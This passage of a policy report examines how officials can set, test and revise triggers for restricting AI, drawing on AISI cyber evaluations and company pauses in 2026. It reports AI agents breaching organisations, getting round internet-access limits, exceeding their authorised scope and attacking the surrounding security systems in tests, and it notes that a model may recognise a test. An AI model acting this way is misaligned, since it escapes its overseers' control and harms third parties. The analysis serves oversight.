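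An incident rate can fall by chance even when the underlying risk hasn't changed. Suppose a government restricts AI agents after four class 3 incidents in a year (those in which a model takes private data or disrupts somebody else's system), and lifts the restriction after a year with no more than one. If the true average is still two a year, 41% of years will have no more than one incident by chance. Requiring two such years in a row cuts the figure to 16%, but keeps a harmless system under restriction for longer.

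California's proposal would require officials to withdraw a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident and revise its safety guidance, UA.News reports. "Passed" needs to be defined as carefully as "imminent", because switching off a swarm of agents ends the attack at once but may leave the flaw that let them escape. Officials could lift an order in two steps, first allowing limited use for testing, then full use once the developer has shown that it has fixed the flaw.

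Officials can also end a measure by negotiation, as they did with Fable 5. Negotiation is flexible, but a government that can set its terms after cutting off a company's customers may ask for concessions unrelated to the danger. An expiry date helps because officials then have to justify keeping the measure, and the company doesn't have to make concessions to end it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September, has no trigger. It would ban superintelligence permanently and immediately pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The pause would start with the law, so Congress couldn't miss the moment to begin it. The bill's weakness is that if Congress could not agree on the rules, the pause would stay in force regardless of what anyone learned about the danger.

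### Whether pledges hold

AI companies had made their own if-then commitments, which are promises about what they would do if a trigger fired. Skladany considers these commitments insufficient because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties, and let private companies judge what is safe enough. Several of the commitments came under pressure in 2026.

In February, Anthropic dropped its strictest promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for a model's abilities. Semafor reported that under the revised policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that the purpose was to avoid a slowdown. The reasoning has some force, because a careful company that stops alone may just let a less careful one take the lead. But Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the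 exception would cover most of the situations where the pledge might have mattered.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic later made a slowdown pledge that applied only if every rival did the same. Yet in the months after February, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped work several times without waiting for each other. The first and fifth entries in the table come from Reuters, the second from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the third from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the fourth from the Press Trust of India, and the last from The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

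| 2026 | What the company held back | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that lacked stronger controls | OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating | Release began on 3 September |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier kinds of training | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Several weeks |
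| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent got round limits on internet access | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks |

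The first entry is the best evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI's framework included a "Critical" level, and when the company could not rule out that Astra had reached it, it stopped the work that lacked stronger controls. Less than four weeks later, it began to release the model with its most dangerous abilities restricted. Most of the other pauses followed an incident or a bad test result, and no published rule appears to have set their length in advance.

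Anthropic's delay in November went beyond what its revised policy seems to require. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the full internal use of one of them.

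Outsiders can hardly check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But the delay is probably real, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. It is less clear how much the delay cost Anthropic. The company released two new models in November, and its shares rose on the day of the announcement, though index funds were also buying the stock that day.

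The companies that gave a length for these pauses reported weeks, and in each case the company that paused decided when to resume. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a short time, even with competitors close behind. They are weak evidence that one would stop for the nine months that developers need to comply in the example at the start of this section, because Anthropic thinks any American company's lead is likely to be shorter than that. A law that imposed the same duty on all developers on the same day would remove Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge, at least among companies the law covers.

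## Testing a trigger against past events and revising it

Officials can test a trigger in two ways before they rely on it. In a simulation, they generate many possible futures and count how often the trigger fires too late or unnecessarily. In a replay, they apply it to past readings in the order they arrived. A simulation is only as good as its model, whereas a replay uses real events but covers only one history.

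### Simulating late and needless alarms

Raso and colleagues used both methods on their hypothetical flood plan for Niamey. For the simulation, they modelled each year's highest river flow using two unknowns, the typical size of the yearly peak and how much the peaks vary. The city's levees hold back up to 2,000 cubic metres a second. The researchers varied both unknowns, found the combinations at which the river would overtop the levees once in 25 years, and calculated the range of readings each signpost could give.

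Their equations also give the chance of each kind of error if we assign values to the river, and the values here are invented. At first, a flood overtops the levees about once in 55 years. The risk then rises to the limit of once in 25 years, either because every peak grows by 160 cubic metres a second or because the peaks become a quarter more variable.

| Signpost and trigger (cubic metres a second) | False alarm at the start | Missed alarm if every peak grows | Missed alarm if peaks only vary more |
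|---|---|---|---|
| 15-year average above 1,400 | 10% | 13% | 75% |
| 25-year maximum above 1,950 | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| 25-year maximum above 2,290 | 10% | 79% | 73% |

As before, the average hardly responds when only the variability of the peaks increases. The maximum can detect both changes, but only with a trigger so low that it gives a false alarm almost half the time. Raising the trigger to reduce false alarms would make it miss more real changes, so these planners would need more data, perhaps from neighbouring gauges.

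The real errors would probably be larger. The model assumes conditions stay the same throughout each 15- or 25-year window, but the river changed quickly in the records up to 2013 that Raso and colleagues replayed.

Officials could simulate the month-long AI project in the same way. Suppose they run 1,000 futures. The time horizon doubles every 89 days in 200 of them, every 4 months in 400 and every 7 months in 200, and progress stops at 20 hours in the other 200. If the response takes 24 months, a trigger of 2.6 hours fires late in the 200 fastest futures and needlessly in the 200 where progress stops. A trigger of 34 minutes is never late but fires needlessly in the same 200. A trigger of 42 hours never fires needlessly, but it is late in all 800 futures that reach the danger level.

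The counts depend on how many futures the planner assigns to each rate, and nobody has the decades of AI records needed to estimate that. A simulation is therefore better for comparing triggers than for predicting how often a given trigger will fail.

### The cyber record of 2025 and 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many AI models on the same tasks, so there is a short but detailed record of how well AI can attack computer systems. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

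AISI's readings up to May come from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the last row comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's ratings come from its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026).

| Date | What happened |
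|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months |
| February 2026 | AISI cuts the estimate to 4.7 months. OpenAI releases the first model it treats as "High" in cyber capability. Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, which averages 16 of the 32 steps |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview averages 22 steps and becomes the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts |
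| May 2026 | AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finishes in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completes a second simulated network |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is "Critical" |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two Astra models have solved its hardest network, Zero Energy |

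A model finished The Last Ones five months after the November estimate, far sooner than an official extrapolating from that estimate would have expected. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Twenty hours is 75 times as long. Models would take just over four years to cover that gap if the task length doubled every 8 months, and almost two and a half years if it doubled every 4.7 months.

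Most of this error comes from comparing two different scales. AISI based the 16-minute figure on short, self-contained tasks, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and an 80% success rate. In The Last Ones, Mythos Preview could use 100 million tokens per attempt and still failed seven times out of ten. A government worried about an attacker who can make many attempts should have used the second scale.

### Replaying a trigger

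In January 2026 no model had finished The Last Ones, so an official choosing a trigger might reasonably have set it at half the steps. Opus 4.6 averaged exactly half. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* dates the model to February, so the length of the warning depends on which day that month testers could have had the result. The table shows the warning time before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

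| Trigger: average steps out of 32 | First model known to reach it | Warning before Mythos Preview | Warning before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025), or an earlier model | At least 128 days | At least 223 days |
| 16 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 38 to 65 days | 133 to 160 days |
| 24 | None by April | None | Uncertain, but shorter |

The first row is an estimate. AISI reports that the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 and stalled at about step 11, which implies that Opus 4.5 had passed step 8.

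In the last row, Mythos Preview took over the whole network three times, but its failed attempts pulled its average down to 22 steps, so a trigger set at an average of 24 would not have fired. A better trigger would fire on either a given average or a given number of completions.

These figures also assume that AISI tested each model on the day of its release and told the responsible official at once. AISI published Opus 4.6's average in the same April post as Mythos Preview's completions, so anybody who relied on that post learned at the same time that the trigger had fired and that a model had finished the attack. Cost does not explain such a delay, since AISI puts a full attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, or $850 for ten.

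But ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a one-in-ten chance of finishing has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, but only a 41% chance in five. A trigger that fires on the first completion must therefore specify the number of attempts. Published counts can also change. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI gave 3 of 10 in May. A trigger set at three completions would have fired only on AISI's count.

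As a trigger, OpenAI's "High" rating, which came in February, would have given about as much warning of the breach as the half-way trigger. "Critical" would have given none, because OpenAI did not conclude until 6 August, 26 days after the attack began, that it could not rule out that level. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated only "High", and not Astra, so the danger level for this kind of harm was below OpenAI's top category.

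### Which responses would have been in time

The table compares the half-way trigger's warning with the time that responses took in recorded cases, several of them from earlier sections.

| Response | Time in a recorded case | In time for Mythos Preview? | In time for the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government advice to organisations | Same day as the test result (December) | Yes | Yes |
| Company pauses work that lacks controls | 1 day (OpenAI, August) | Yes | Yes |
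| Government order to one company | 3 days (Fable 5) | Yes | Yes |
| New security requirements inside a company | 39 days (OpenAI, July to August) | Probably | Yes |
| Change to a threshold under a delegated power | 3 to 6 months after adoption | No | Possibly |
| Amendment to an existing law | 8 months | No | No |
| New law | 51 months | No | No |

The 39 days run from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, to 28 August, when it restarted its large training run under the new requirements.

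The fastest response depends on other people acting. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that when AISI published its December result, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, told organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". The agency's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of the advice was new. Organisations that had ignored it may need months to follow it.

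A government would have had more time for a response aimed at open models. AISI found that the best open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability. If that gap held, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, six to nine months after the half-way trigger fired. A government that amended an existing law in eight months might then have acted in time. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

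A response has to be appropriate as well as timely. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, the company needed to apply those safeguards to an internal test, and officials would not have known from a score for hacking skill to ask for that.

OpenAI has since built a test that comes closer. It gives a model very hard hacking tasks and checks whether the model attacks the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assignment. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the simulated tests and Astra in none. Astra is the more capable hacker, so a trigger based on skill would rank the two models in the opposite order from one based on this behaviour. But Astra's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI both designed the test and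 trained the model, and Astra may have recognised the test.

### Why a replay flatters the trigger

The half-way trigger looks good partly because its author already knew the results. Opus 4.6 averaged exactly 16 steps, so a trigger of "at least half" fires in February, while "more than half" does not fire until April. An official choosing the threshold in January could have defended two thirds as easily as half.

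One breach is also too little to test a trigger against. Any rule that fired in February would have appeared to predict the events of April and July, even an arbitrary rule based on the calendar. The record contains no long period in which attack skill rose and no harm followed, so a replay cannot show how often the trigger gives a false alarm.

Officials can guard against this by choosing the trigger from the earlier part of the record and testing it on the rest. They can test the half-way rule this way on Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI built this network with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Building it took five months, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that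 a model solved it on first use. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The half-way rule would have given no warning here. Without a planted route, testers have no fixed list of steps to count, and the success rate went from zero to 100% between one model and the next. AISI also published the result 89 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so some customers already had a model with this ability, though their version had safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test.

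A partial score can only give warning while models are in the middle of a test's range. Officials should therefore run several tests of different difficulty and write down the trigger for each test before anyone has used it. They should publish every trigger value they tried in a replay of past events, because the best of twenty values will look good by luck.

### Rehearsing the decision

Replaying past events shows when a trigger would have been met, but not whether officials would have acted on it. A government can test this with an exercise in which the responsible officials receive realistic readings and must decide by a deadline whether to issue the order.

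The Zero Energy result would make good material because it has real caveats. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automatic protection but no human defenders, that some Windows security features were off, and that a faulty router let the models reach internal systems from outside. The players would have to decide whether such a result reaches the trigger, whether to order another test, and who signs off. An organiser could then add a letter from the developer's lawyers, or make the responsible official unavailable.

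Some of the exercises should use readings that do not justify action. If every exercise ends in an order, the players get used to issuing orders and the government learns nothing about its false alarms. The organisers should also time each stage. If a plan allows two months for the decision and the players spend three weeks agreeing on which law applies, the government can fix that delay before a real case arises.

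An exercise shortens the lead time only if someone has to fix the problems it reveals by a set date. In October 2016, the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. The organisers concluded that the country's plans could not cope with the demands of a severe pandemic. The government did not publish their report until October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

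### Who may change a trigger, and how

Replays and exercises will reveal reasons to change a trigger, and AISI's estimates show how soon a change can be needed. For a response that takes 12 months, the threshold formula puts the trigger at 35% of the danger level if the indicator doubles every 8 months, and at 17% if it doubles every 4.7 months. A government using AISI's estimates would have had to halve its trigger after three months. Both models that AISI tested next exceeded even the faster trend.

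Developers cannot prepare for a trigger that keeps changing. One way to limit revisions is to ignore changes in the estimate that chance could explain. AISI found that leaving out any single model moved its 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the trigger at 13% to 19% of the danger level. A new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months is no reason to revise the trigger, but the earlier estimate of 8 months was far outside that range.

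Each input to the formula calls for a different kind of judgement, so the rules can assign each one to a different body. The rules might look like this.

| What changes | Who decides | Evidence needed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | The testing body | A demonstrable error, with results under both the old and new methods | Immediate, with reasons published |
| Doubling time | The testing body, by a published formula | An estimate outside the previous range | Next quarterly review |
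| Lead time | The regulator | An exercise or real response that took more or less time than planned | Next quarterly review |
| Danger level | Legislators, or a regulator they authorise | New evidence about the harm or the defences against it | Three months |

The danger level needs the strictest rule because raising it is the easiest way to avoid acting. Three months' notice is not enough protection, since an indicator that doubles every 4.7 months grows by 56% in that time. The rules could also forbid raising the danger level while the latest reading is within one doubling of the trigger. If officials then suspected a false alarm, they could stop the response and publish their reasons without changing the trigger.

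### A correction or an escape

Two changes from 2026 show how hard it can be to tell a justified correction from a threshold moved to avoid crossing it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will repair Zero Energy by changing the network so that models no longer start further inside it than the testers intended. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 biological threshold two weeks before reporting that Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

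Both changes make it harder for a model to reach the threshold, so the direction of a change does not show why it was made. AISI's case is stronger because it published the flawed result before correcting the set-up, and because another engineer could confirm that the router was faulty. According to Mathur, the next version will also test two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so some comparison with the Astra results will still be possible.

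Anthropic's reason was that it was clarifying what the threshold had always meant. That is a matter of interpretation, and the company gains if the new wording spares it stricter safeguards. The timing is suspicious but does not prove a motive. Anthropic may have noticed the ambiguity only because it was assessing Mythos 5, since people usually discover that a definition is unclear when they apply it. Of the changes in the 2026 record, this one comes closest to moving a threshold to avoid crossing it, but the public evidence does not establish that this was the purpose.

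It matters whether the same people would have changed the trigger if the latest reading had been low. Outsiders can rarely tell directly, so a regulator could require anyone who proposes a change to disclose every relevant test result they had seen by that date. The rule should also apply to officials who lower a threshold, since a government could lower one to catch a single company it dislikes.
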